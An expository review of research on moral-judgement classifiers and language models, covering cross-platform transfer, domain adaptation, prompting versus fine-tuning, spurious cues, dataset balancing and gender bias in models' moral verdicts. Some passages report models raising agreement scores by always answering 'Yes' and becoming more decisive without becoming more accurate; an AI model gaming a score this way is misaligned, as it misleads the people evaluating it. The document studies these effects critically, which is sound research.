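Four of the five flagged comments are correct, so precision is 80%. The model missed 96 of the 100 comments it was supposed to find, so recall is 4%. F1 is about 8, as in the study. Precision doesn't count missed comments, so a classifier can keep it high by flagging only the most obvious cases. The share of correct decisions is also misleading, since it is 90.3% here and a program that never flagged anything would get 90%.

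The micro-F1 stayed as high as 62.3 because the model labelled almost every Reddit comment non-moral, and most of them were. For the same reason, it got the complete set of labels right for 64.3% of the comments. The model trained on Reddit managed 64.5%, so transfer looks perfect if this is the only measure used.

Naranbat and colleagues think that Twitter-trained models learn narrow cues that don't work in longer and more varied Reddit comments. That is plausible, but their choice of labels probably contributed to the collapse. The Twitter corpus labels care and harm separately, and the researchers kept only the virtue labels. The Reddit corpus has one label for both sides, so a comment that condemns cruelty counts as care. A model trained on the Twitter labels had no examples of such comments counting as care.

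A rough calculation suggests that the labels don't fully explain the model's low recall on Reddit. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, used a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds to divide the Reddit labels into virtues and vices. It classed about 42% of the care comments as virtues. If the Twitter-trained model had found those as reliably as it found care on Twitter, and missed the rest, its recall would have been about 23%. Its actual recall was 4%, so most of the loss must have other causes, unless the division by tone is badly wrong.

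The study also proposes a measure of label stability called Moral Fairness Consistency. Loyalty scores highest on it, at 0.96, but loyalty's recall fell from 53% to 3% between Twitter and Reddit. The measure is high whenever a label appears about equally often in the output in both directions of transfer, whether or not the output is correct. Naranbat and colleagues report that it has a perfect negative correlation with an existing measure, the demographic parity difference. This is because, in their figures, the new measure equals one minus the old one for every label.

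### Giving more weight to similar examples

Researchers have tried to improve transfer by changing how they train classifiers. The simplest method, instance weighting, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new topic. *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (Huang, Wormley and Cohen, 2022) uses a second network to estimate the probability *w* that a tweet comes from the new topic, then multiplies the loss on that tweet's moral label by *w*. If the new topic is Hurricane Sandy, an election tweet that resembles tweets about the hurricane might have a weight of 0.8, and one full of candidates' names a weight of 0.1.

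The method assumes that topics with similar wording also have similar moral labels. Huang and colleagues' own comparison of the seven Twitter topics gives little support for this. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.165 and not statistically significant.

Even so, weighting improved the scores on all seven topics. Averaged over the topics, it raised BERT's F1 from 75.6 to 77.4 and that of an older type of network from 68.1 to 72.6. The paper reports improvements of up to 12.1%, but that figure is relative, and the baseline includes models trained only on the new topic. For a BERT model trained with data from six other topics, the gain is about 2 points.

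These results conflict with the earlier ones on the same corpus. BERT trained on the other six topics beat BERT trained on the test topic in every test by Huang and colleagues, even without weighting, but had a lower micro-F1 in every test by Liscio and colleagues.

The most likely reason is the amount of training data. Huang and colleagues kept 80% of each new topic for testing. If they tested the single-topic models on the same tweets, those models could have trained on at most 20% of the topic, whereas Liscio and colleagues used 90%. Liscio and colleagues also kept tweets on which no label had enough votes and counted them as non-moral, which probably made their test harder. Huang and colleagues dropped these tweets. They also used labelled tweets from the new topic to choose the training settings, so their method does not fully test transfer to a topic without labels.

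### Hiding the source from the classifier

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove the differences between sources from the model's internal representation of a text. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, attached two classifiers to BERT. One predicts the moral labels and the other predicts which dataset a text came from. Leaving out two terms that stop BERT from drifting too far from its original state, the combined loss is

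L = L_moral − λ · L_source

where λ sets the strength of the second part. The source classifier learns to lower L_source by recognising the datasets. BERT has the opposite goal because of the minus sign, and training changes it so that the source classifier does worse. At the same time, BERT has to keep L_moral low, so it can't simply discard all information. If the method works, the representation still contains what the moral classifier needs but no longer reveals whether a text is a tweet about COVID-19 or a sentence from the news.

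The two goals can conflict. In Guo and colleagues' data, most of the moral COVID-19 tweets are about care or harm, so detecting care helps to identify the source. Removing information about the source may therefore also remove some of the information needed to detect care.

Guo and colleagues gave more weight to examples of rare labels to deal with the difference in label frequencies. They tested their system on 28 combinations of training and test data from four datasets: the Twitter corpus, tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of the US Congress, and news articles. The system could also use unlabelled texts from the test source. The full system beat plain BERT in every combination. For example, when trained on the other three datasets and tested on the Twitter corpus, it had an F1 of 43, compared with 31 for plain BERT. A much older method, which compares a text with lists of moral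 words and needs no labelled examples, scored 38.

Most of the gain came from the label weights. Over the 28 combinations, adversarial training alone raised F1 by an average of about 3 points, and weighting the labels added about 6 more. The weights work much like a lower threshold for flagging a text. In one extreme case, a test on 370 Congress tweets of which 36 expressed authority, the weights raised recall for authority from 19% to 97%, but precision was 12%, so the model must have flagged roughly 290 of the tweets. Its F1 was 21, compared with 18 for flagging every tweet.

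The study also tried cleaning the training data with AFLite, the filter that removes items a simple model can classify easily, with mixed results. When BERT was trained on the Twitter corpus and tested on COVID-19 tweets, filtering raised F1 from 49 to 61, above the full adversarial system's 56. When it was trained on news and tested on the same tweets, filtering lowered F1 from 32 to 23. Guo and colleagues suggest that the filter may remove relevant examples when the data are noisy.

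### Training on several platforms at once

A simpler approach is to combine datasets and fine-tune as usual. Mformer consists of five RoBERTa classifiers, one for each foundation, trained on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* reports its results as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random text with the label higher than a random text without it (50% for guessing).

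On held-out texts from the three training sources, Mformer's AUC was between 83% and 85% for every foundation. On four outside datasets, its AUC was 81% to 86% for arguments from online debates, 70% to 80% for rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, 65% to 75% for similar rules about chatbots' replies, and 75% (loyalty) to 95% (authority) for short descriptions of wrongdoing written by psychologists. Mformer beat word lists and simpler classifiers in nearly every case. The comparison did not include the same RoBERTa model trained on a single platform, so we can't tell how much combining the data contributed to these results.

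Adding training data doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues found that plain BERT scored 35 on the Twitter corpus after training on COVID-19 and Congress tweets, but 31 when they added news articles. The news labels came from a different procedure, in which crowdworkers highlighted passages.

Part of the gap between Mformer's good results and the collapse in recall on Reddit comes from the data. Mformer had trained on Reddit comments, and its developers merged each virtue with its vice, so its labels meant roughly the same thing on every platform. The results also use different measures. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas precision and recall depend on the threshold above which the classifier flags a text. If every comment about care scored 0.3 and every other comment scored 0.1, AUC would be 100%, but a threshold of 0.5 would give a recall of zero.

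Naranbat and colleagues do not report AUC, so their Twitter-trained models may have ranked Reddit comments better than the recall figures suggest. In that case, a lower threshold would recover some of the comments the models missed. Choosing that threshold takes some labelled examples, and somebody with none from the new platform would have to guess. *Less Is Moral* (2026), a comparison that includes Mformer, sets a separate threshold for each label on validation data before calculating F1.

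In MoralBERT, Preniqi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pooled data from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, with and without adversarial training. On held-out texts from the same platforms, average F1 was 45 without adversarial training and 48 with it. When they trained on Twitter and Reddit alone and tested on 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, the scores were 22 and 24. They call this improvement marginal, and it is smaller than the uncertainty of about 3 points they give for each score.

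Different baselines explain most of the gap between this result and Guo and colleagues' much larger gain. Both versions of MoralBERT use weights for rare labels, so comparing them measures only what adversarial training adds, but Guo and colleagues' plain BERT had no such weights. The two studies roughly agree that adversarial training alone adds 2 or 3 points.

Failed transfer also explains only part of the drop from 48 to 24. The Facebook posts have different label frequencies, which affect F1, and their annotators agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement). Even a model trained on these posts might not score very high.

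### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

A prompted model is not trained on one platform's labels, so those labels cannot mislead it on another. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested prompting on 16 datasets that cover moral foundations and three other theories of morals and values. They mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model.

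Chen and colleagues' main finding about prompts is that the model labels texts more accurately when it assigns all the labels in one answer. In earlier work, researchers had asked about each foundation separately. On the Reddit corpus, asking about all of them together raised F1 from 21 to 43 for authority and from 14 to 38 for purity. They think it helps the model to have information about which other concerns a text expresses. This is supported by the fact that separate questions worked about as well once the prompt included the model's answers for the other four foundations.

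The comparison with Mformer covers four of the 16 datasets, the same outside ones on which its developers had tested it. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. Each dataset has five foundations, which gives 20 cases to compare. GPT-4o-mini with only a prompt had the highest AUC in 12. The fine-tuned version beat Mformer in 17, so a larger model helped, but it did not consistently beat the prompted version. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse.

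Mformer still outperformed the prompted model on the three sources it was trained on. This helps explain why *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared fine-tuning and prompting on Twitter and Reddit data, concludes that fine-tuning remains superior. The two papers would disagree only if that conclusion were also meant to cover sources the classifier was not trained on.

MoralBERT's results follow the same pattern. On the platforms used to train MoralBERT, its adversarial version scored 48, while GPT-4, prompted without examples, scored 31. On Facebook, they scored 24 and 25. The gap closed mostly because the adversarial version's score halved. For liberty, a sixth foundation that some researchers add to the usual five, GPT-4 scored 39 on Facebook and both versions of MoralBERT scored 19.

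The prompted models' advantage on new data is modest and may be overstated. All four outside datasets were public before GPT-4o-mini was released, so the model may have seen some of their texts and labels in its original training. Chen and colleagues did not tune their prompt to these datasets, however, because they chose it using the Twitter, news and Reddit data.

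## Why can higher accuracy on familiar data fail to transfer?

Suppose a classifier can base its verdicts on either a moral feature, such as whether somebody gets hurt, or a surface cue. The moral feature gives the right label 85% of the time in any collection of texts. The surface cue gives the right label 95% of the time in the training data but only 55% of the time elsewhere.

| Verdicts based on | Training data and held-out test | Other data |
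|---|---|---|
| The moral feature | 85% | 85% |
| The cue | 95% | 55% |
| Change from feature to cue | +10 points | −30 points |

Training lowers the loss on familiar data, so it favours the cue, and a held-out test set from the same source can't reveal the problem. Anyone choosing between two classifiers by their test scores would pick the one that does worse on other data. If a share *q* of the texts a classifier is used on come from elsewhere, the cue's accuracy is 95 − 40*q* per cent, which drops below 85% once *q* exceeds a quarter.

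Giving the classifier both the moral feature and the cue doesn't solve this. If the two labels are equally common and the feature and the cue make independent errors, the cue's label is correct in 77% of the training cases where they disagree. A classifier that has learned these probabilities perfectly will therefore always predict the cue's label, and the moral feature will affect only its confidence.

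The familiar data contain some evidence against the cue. Among 1,000 test items, the cue is wrong on 50, and the moral feature is right on about 42 of those. But those 50 items are only 5% of the test, so they hardly affect the score.

These numbers are invented, and real classifiers combine many features. Researchers have also found that transfer can fail for reasons that don't involve this kind of cue.

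### Morally similar situations can have little else in common

A moral feature may be harder to learn than a surface cue. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives two situations from Social Chemistry: kicking a child out of his birthday party, and not telling your mother that you smoke weed. Both are labelled as subverting authority, but they share almost no words and are about quite different things.

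Language models learn what words mean from the contexts they appear in, so they represent texts about similar things in similar ways. But moral classification requires them to give the same label to texts they represent very differently. Liu and colleagues argue that a model will therefore tend to label a new situation correctly only if its training data included a similar one.

Researchers fine-tuned BERT to identify the moral foundation behind either a situation or a rule of thumb. They used 7,500 examples at a time from Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, which contains prompts and chatbots' replies. For the rules of thumb, BERT's training accuracy approached 100% within a few passes through the data, but its accuracy on the development set stayed much lower. The gap was small in the comparison task, sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a sentence from a film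 review is positive or negative.

A second test increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to as many as 210,000. Accuracy on sentiment rose towards 100%, but accuracy on moral foundations improved only slightly for the chatbot replies and not at all for Social Chemistry.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the high training accuracy that the moral task isn't too difficult. However, a large network can memorise examples even when their labels are inconsistent, and its accuracy on new examples will then be low whatever it has learned about morality. People probably agree more about whether a film review is favourable than about which foundation a situation involves. The second test also used crude labels. For Social Chemistry, one class was loyalty and the other combined care, fairness, authority and purity. If loyalty was rare, a model could score well from the start by always choosing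 the other class, which would leave little room for improvement.

The researchers also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write a short judgement such as "you should". They tested whether the models did better when they named the moral foundation first. The table shows the word overlap between the models' judgements and the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
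|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, judgement only | 0.230 | 0.440 |
| Social Chemistry, foundation first | 0.464 | 0.411 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, judgement only | 0.071 | 0.109 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, foundation first | 0.314 | 0.254 |

Naming the foundation first helped in three of the four cases. But word overlap is a poor measure of whether a judgement is right, because opposite judgements can share words ("it's good" and "it's bad") and similar ones can share none ("rude" and "it's wrong").

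To find out where the improvement came from, Liu and colleagues looked at which training examples each model represented most similarly to a given test situation. In at least 91% of cases, the model gave a higher probability to the judgements or rules attached to the more similar examples. This fits their argument, but we would expect the same of almost any model, because a model computes its output from these representations.

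They then checked how many of the ten most similar training situations involved the same moral foundation as the test situation. Naming the foundation during training mostly didn't increase this number, so they concluded that the models were still generalising from similar meaning rather than from moral similarity. Their comparison with sentiment analysis weakens this conclusion. Models generalise well on that task, yet only about half of the ten most similar examples had the right label, which is what chance would give with two labels.

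The argument about textual distance is plausible, but these experiments don't separate the effect of distance well from that of inconsistent labels. They suggest why a cue might be easier to learn than a moral feature, but they measure generalisation only within a dataset, not to a new source.

If models generalise poorly because they go straight from text to verdict, training them on the steps in between may help. In a follow-up study, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a large model write out these steps for training examples: what the actions are, what they would lead to, which moral foundations they uphold or violate, and whether the reply approves of them. Smaller models trained on these explanations generalised substantially better. The researchers used only the 26% of the Moral Integrity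 Corpus on which all annotators agreed, which reduces label inconsistency but excludes disputed cases.

*MoralReason* (2025) also reports success with training on reasoning. Its models learned to apply a given moral theory to scenarios that were not in their training data, and their alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences. Applying a named theory is probably a more uniform task than predicting what people will say. The dataset extends a single collection of 680 ambiguous scenarios, so the test scenarios may resemble the training examples in style. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that moral training can't generalise at all.

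### Higher scores without better judgement

A model can also improve its score by learning which answer is most common. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 150 people who judged how four pirates divided a treasure. In a typical question, participants saw what ten items were worth to them and which ones they received, then said whether this share was acceptable. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on 1,190 of the people's answers and tested it on 310 answers about other divisions.

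In two versions of the question, Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 27.4% to 79.5% and from 5.7% to 64.2%. But it answered "Yes" every time, so its new scores are just the percentages of people who said "Yes", which a program could match while ignoring the question. Google's Gemma-3-27B got exactly the same two scores after fine-tuning, so it had probably learned to do the same.

A model that always answers "Yes" would fail badly on a different mix of cases. In another version of the question, people accepted unusually small shares only about 5% of the time, so the model would match their answers just as rarely.

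Averaged over all five versions, Phi-4's agreement rose from 46.0% to 72.8%, but the starting point was unusually low. In the main experiment, Phi-4 matched 67.4% of people's answers without fine-tuning, when the prompt included earlier questions and answers. Han and colleagues left that history out of the fine-tuning data. The original 5.7% is also odd, because always answering "No" would have scored 35.8%. Phi-4 may have given some answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't use, in which case fine-tuning partly taught it the format.

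In two of the five versions, the question was whether the participant would keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. Fine-tuning raised Phi-4's score on one and lowered it on the other, while Gemma-3's score fell on both, from 70.1% to 16.4% and from 58.2% to 17.9%. Han and colleagues attribute the drops to the small dataset rather than to fine-tuning itself.

Training can also reward a quality that people associate with good judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it preferred. The researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

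The trained model was more consistent, changing its choice in 6.6% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, compared with 14.3% before training. But its accuracy in picking the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Training also made it use words such as "must" and "should" much more often, the stylistic features that its own judging rewarded most. The loss of accuracy is small, and nobody had trained the model on correct verdicts, so this isn't a direct test of a moral-judgement classifier, but it illustrates how a model can become more decisive without becoming more accurate.

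### Learning one set of norms and keeping another

High accuracy on familiar data is also weak evidence of which norms a model will apply to other data. *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* (Kiehne, Kroll and Balke, 2022) tested this by inverting the norms in Moral Stories. For example, a language model rewrote "Not tipping your server is rude" as "You should not tip your server", and the researchers swapped the labels of the two accompanying actions. Annotators judged about 95% of 200 sampled rewrites correct.

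The researchers gave each classifier a norm and an action and asked whether the action was moral by that norm. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the seven models.

| Model | Trained on original norms: tested on original / inverted | Trained on inverted norms: tested on inverted / original |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 78.0 / 22.1 | 77.0 / 23.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.5 / 43.7 | 91.4 / 23.1 |
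| ALBERT-xxlarge | 94.2 / 45.5 | 93.0 / 27.8 |

The models learned the inverted norms almost as well as the original ones. Each model did worse than chance on the opposite set, even though the input included the right norm.

DistilBERT's two scores in the first column add up to almost exactly 100. They would do so if it ignored the norm, because it would then give each action the same verdict both times and be right once. ALBERT's two scores add up to about 140, so it must have been right both times for at least 40% of the actions.

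Kiehne and colleagues also created a set of "optional" norms, such as "It is okay to tip your server", under which both actions are acceptable. Models trained only on this set always predicted "moral", much as Phi-4 always output "Yes". But ALBERT scored 90.8% on the original norms and 88.1% on the inverted ones when trained on all three sets together.

In the combined data, the same action has different labels under different norms, so a model has to use the norm to do well. In the original data, the norm usually agrees with common opinion, so a model can often predict the label without it. ALBERT's earlier failure on inverted norms therefore came mostly from training data that often didn't require the norm, rather than from an inability to use it.

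Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to norms outside the task. In *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024) turned each of the 12,000 norms in Moral Stories into a sentence with a gap, such as "It is ___ to neglect children". For up to nine wordings of each norm, they compared the total probabilities that a model assigned to positive and negative words in the gap. They tested 15 models before and after fine-tuning on each of four tasks. The table gives the averages in per cent.

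| Fine-tuned on | Agreement with the original norms | Contradictions between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5 | 20.6 |
| Moral Stories | 82.7 | 16.8 |
| Moral Stories with inverted norms | 63.8 | 27.2 |
| Detecting hate speech | 73.9 | 21.8 |
| Judging what plausibly happens next | 66.5 | 25.2 |

The last task has nothing to do with morality, but it lowered agreement by 11 points. ALBERT, by contrast, reached 92.6% on the task with inverted norms, yet its agreement with the original norms when it filled in gaps fell only from 85.8% to 80.2%. It had learned to give the answers the task required without applying the new norms elsewhere.

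Fine-tuning left some models contradicting themselves. After fine-tuning, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave opposite verdicts in 76.7% of cases when the wording changed from "Stealing from others is" to "If I were stealing from others that would be". Before fine-tuning, its worst pair of wordings produced contradictions in 32.3% of cases.

Some of these changes may have little to do with norms. Kiehne and colleagues also trained the models to answer the tasks by filling in words, so fine-tuning may have changed which words a model tends to produce in any gap. The models are also old and small, with at most seven billion parameters, but something similar may happen in newer ones. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 examples did the most harm for loyalty and purity.

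### Different labelling conventions

A classifier can also score lower on a new dataset because the dataset has different annotators or labelling rules. Suppose three readers label a comment, and each has a 30% chance of thinking it is about fairness. The comment has a 22% chance of getting the fairness label if at least two readers must choose it, as in the Twitter corpus, and a 66% chance if one is enough, as in Mformer's version of the Reddit corpus. The best prediction changes from "no" to "yes", although the comment and the readers are the same.

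A change of annotators has a similar effect. Suppose that a classifier matches one group's labels on 90% of texts, and that a second group would label 85% of those texts the same way as the first. With two possible labels and independent errors, the classifier matches the second group on

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%

of the texts. Its score falls by 12 points, but it predicts the first group's verdicts as well as ever.

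This effect doesn't show up in ordinary benchmarks because, as Kiehne and colleagues point out, the test labels often come from the same population as the training labels. To measure it, researchers could have annotators from the original population relabel a sample of the new texts. If the classifier does about as well on the relabelled sample as on the old test set, the two groups of annotators disagree and the classifier has not failed. If it does much worse, it has probably relied on patterns that don't carry over to the new texts.

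The conventions also affect which threshold a classifier should use to assign a label. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* took a BERT trained on other data and tested it on the Reddit corpus. The model found 60% of the comments about authority, and its AUC for authority was 77.5%, compared with 86.9% for a BERT trained on that corpus. In Naranbat and colleagues' study, recall collapsed almost completely between Twitter and Reddit, a much larger loss that may be partly due to a badly placed threshold.

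### What makes a cue spurious?

Researchers usually call a misleading cue a "spurious correlation", but they mean different things by it. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and could help with prediction.

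Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The others mostly relied on one or more of four less formal ideas. The table applies each to the word "drunk" as a cue that a narrator did something wrong.

| A cue is spurious if | Share of papers | Is "drunk" spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 44% | It depends on the new data |
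| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% | Not if the narrator was driving, but probably if they were watching television |
| Using it does harm | 28% | Perhaps, if it leads to unfair verdicts on people with an addiction |
| A human would not use it | 18% | No, since people do take it into account |

Whether a cue counts as spurious therefore depends on the definition used. The outcomes of actions in Moral Stories are a similar case, since people do consider outcomes when making moral judgements, but outcomes in that dataset predict the label unusually reliably.

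The most popular definition of a spurious cue is also incomplete. As with shortcuts, whether a cue is spurious depends on which new data are meant, and Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely specify this. No cue works on every possible dataset, so requiring complete generality would make every cue spurious.

### Why not balance the dataset?

If cues are the problem, an obvious remedy is to add or remove training examples until the cues no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't work completely. They start from the strictest definition, by which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A dataset with two labels is balanced in this sense if

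p(label | word) = 1/2

for every word and both labels. The word "stole" would then appear equally often in acts that are wrong and acts that are not.

Word combinations can still give the label away. The following four cases are balanced for single words:

| | A surprise party | A crime |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Revealing | Wrong | Not wrong |

"Concealing", "revealing", "party" and "crime" each appear once with each label, so none of them predicts the label on its own. But a model can memorise the four pairs without learning why secrecy is sometimes wrong. It would then misjudge somebody who reveals a crime only to help the culprit's friends destroy the evidence.

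The next step would be to balance the pairs as well, by adding cases in which revealing a crime is wrong and concealing one is not. A model could then exploit combinations of three words, and so on. If researchers balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, identical texts would have opposite labels and a model would have nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious cues while keeping enough information.

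They also doubt that we should remove every such correlation. Writers leave out most of the context, and readers fill it in with what is usually true. Someone who reads "I stole a bike" will assume that the bike belonged to someone else and that there was no emergency. A classifier trained on data in which half of all thefts were justified would lose a shortcut, but it would also lose the knowledge that theft is usually wrong, so it would have no reason to label this theft wrong.

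This is an argument against balancing everything, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some harmful cues and improve generalisation. In the experiment with inverted norms, for example, every action in the three combined sets is moral under two norms and immoral under one, so the action alone gives no information about the label. ALBERT still reached 92.8% overall because it could use the norm instead. A classifier that saw only the action would have had no other cue to replace the one that balancing removed.

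Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest several alternatives, including training on texts with richer contexts, so that a model learns when a usual association doesn't apply, and letting the model decline to answer. When they gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", it labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, though it could be praise or a complaint. A moral-judgement classifier has the same difficulty when a narrator leaves a child in a car and the text doesn't mention for how long or in what weather.

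They also suggest giving a model a few examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it on a large scale, though it may still have learned misleading associations in its original training.

They argue for keeping the usual associations, except for social stereotypes such as links between gender and profession. They want to stop models from relying on these stereotypes, although they expect balancing to be only partly effective here too. It is less clear how to treat a person's name, which may suggest a gender or ethnicity but can occasionally be relevant to the moral question.

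## Do names and gender change a model's moral verdict?

Names and gender can change a model's moral verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT-base gave the sentence about advising a woman to get sterilised a 37% probability of clear wrongdoing. The probability was 55% when they named the woman Lauren and 46% when they named her Ruth, so changing "Lauren" to "Ruth" changed the verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong". The researchers could not explain the differences.

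One example shows that the classifier is sensitive to names, but it doesn't show a pattern, such as verdicts that favour people called Lauren. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this case to illustrate errors and do not report how many other names they tried. The probability also changed as much as it did partly because the classifier was unsure to begin with. The same change in odds would lower the 99.7% it gave to "I kicked my dog" only to 99.6%.

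### Changing one detail at a time

To look for a pattern, researchers use counterfactual swaps, changing only a name, pronoun or gender in many texts and counting how often the verdict changes. Everything else that could affect the verdict has to stay the same, which takes care. If a pregnant woman becomes a man, someone else in the story has to be pregnant. If a husband becomes a wife, a mixed-sex couple may become a same-sex one. Names also carry information about age, ethnicity and class. Ruth sounds older than Lauren, and the classifier might have treated advice to an older woman as less serious, though this is only a guess.

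Two figures summarise the result. Suppose researchers change a man into a woman in *N* texts, and the verdict becomes more favourable to the woman in *b* of them and less favourable in *c*. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / N

net effect = (b − c) / N

The flip rate measures sensitivity, and the net effect measures bias towards one gender. A model that gives random verdicts when its confidence is low will have a high flip rate and a net effect near zero.

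### The same story with a man and with a woman

In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) built 908 pairs of short stories from Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry, with a man as the main character in one story and a woman in the other. They asked ten prompted models whether the character's action was moral, immoral, both or impossible to say. The table gives results for six of them. The net effect, in percentage points, is calculated from the other two columns.

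| Model | Flip rate | Flips that favour the woman | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.0% | 68% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 85% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11.5% | 63% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4% | 86% | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 85% | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 88% | 8.0 |

All ten models favoured women. In one example, a student sits down to watch a video about a school subject and gets distracted by other videos. GPT-3.5-turbo called this immoral when the student was Andrew, on the grounds that he should have been concentrating, and moral when it was Lily, on the grounds that distraction is natural. But some verdicts favoured men. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, approved of Josh waiting outside Penelope's house to drive her to work, but blamed Ashley for doing the same for Mike.

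GPT-4-turbo's verdict flipped less often than GPT-3.5-turbo's, which Bajaj and colleagues count as an improvement. But its flips went more consistently in one direction, so it was worse when measured by net effect.

The flip rates don't measure how often gender matters in ordinary stories, because the researchers chose pairs that were likely to produce flips. They started with about 166,000 scenarios and used a version of GPT-3.5 to find those where its own verdict changed with gender or where it was uncertain. The 908 pairs are about half a per cent of that pool. Using GPT-3.5 for the selection may also have raised the flip rates of the GPT-3.5 models relative to the others.

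Some of the flips probably have nothing to do with gender. When the researchers gave the main character in 200 of the stories another name of the same gender, GPT-3.5 changed its answer in 14% of the stories about men and 12% of those about women. They present this as evidence that their results are robust, but these rates are about half of the model's 24% flip rate. The net effect is more trustworthy, because changes caused by arbitrary names should favour men about as often as women.

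Many pairs also change the genders of two people at once, which makes the verdicts harder to interpret. In a story about a first date, Billy tells Beatrice that he has to shave his armpits every day, and in the other version Jennifer tells Billy the same thing about herself. When the researchers changed only the main character's gender, models tended to comment on the apparent homosexuality, so they changed both. A milder verdict on Jennifer could therefore be due to her gender or her date's.

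### The gender of the other party

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026), a later study, separates the two. It used 11,270 AITA posts about a conflict between the poster and one other person. GPT-4o rewrote each post in all four combinations of the two people's genders, with instructions to change as little as possible, leave bystanders unchanged, move a pregnancy to a character who could be pregnant, and reject posts that made no sense after the swap. Four models then decided whether the poster was at fault. The table gives the percentage of posters they blamed.

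| Model | Man against man | Man against woman | Woman against man | Woman against woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 21 |
| Qwen-32B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The poster comes first in each heading. Making the poster a woman hardly changes the figures, while making the other party a woman raises the blame on the poster in every model. The net effect in favour of women was 2.6 to 9.4 points when the other party's gender changed, and only about 1 to 2 points when the poster's did. The harsher treatment of people in conflict with women could also account for part of what Bajaj and colleagues found, since in stories like the one about the first date, the man is dealing with a woman.

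In one post, the poster refuses to move near a partner's university because of the rent and student debt. When the poster was a man, all four models judged him not at fault if the partner was his boyfriend, but three judged him at fault if the partner was his girlfriend. GPT-5 mini's stated reason was that he was pressuring her over her career.

Sharma and colleagues also report that making the other party a woman multiplies the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. The highest figure is for GPT-5 mini, whose blame rate for male posters rose only from 14% to 23%. These figures are compatible because the multiplier describes the effect within a single post, and posts differ greatly in how blameworthy the poster seems. Multiplying odds of 1 to 1,000 by nine still leaves the poster almost certain to be cleared, so the verdict changes only for posts near the boundary between blaming and clearing the poster.

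Overall, 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts flipped, and 64% to 73% of the flips favoured women. Many flips may be random, since the models don't always give the same answer twice. The researchers ran a sample of 150 posts five times in each version, and GPT-5 mini's answers matched its own majority verdict 90% to 93% of the time. At that rate, two runs on the same text would disagree at least 10% of the time. (If five runs split four to one, 20% of runs differ from the majority and 40% of pairs disagree. If they split three to two, the figures are 40% and 60%.) GPT-5 mini's flip rate after a change of gender was 10.7%, barely above that minimum. But when the other party's gender changed, 84% of its flips favoured women, which random changes would not produce.

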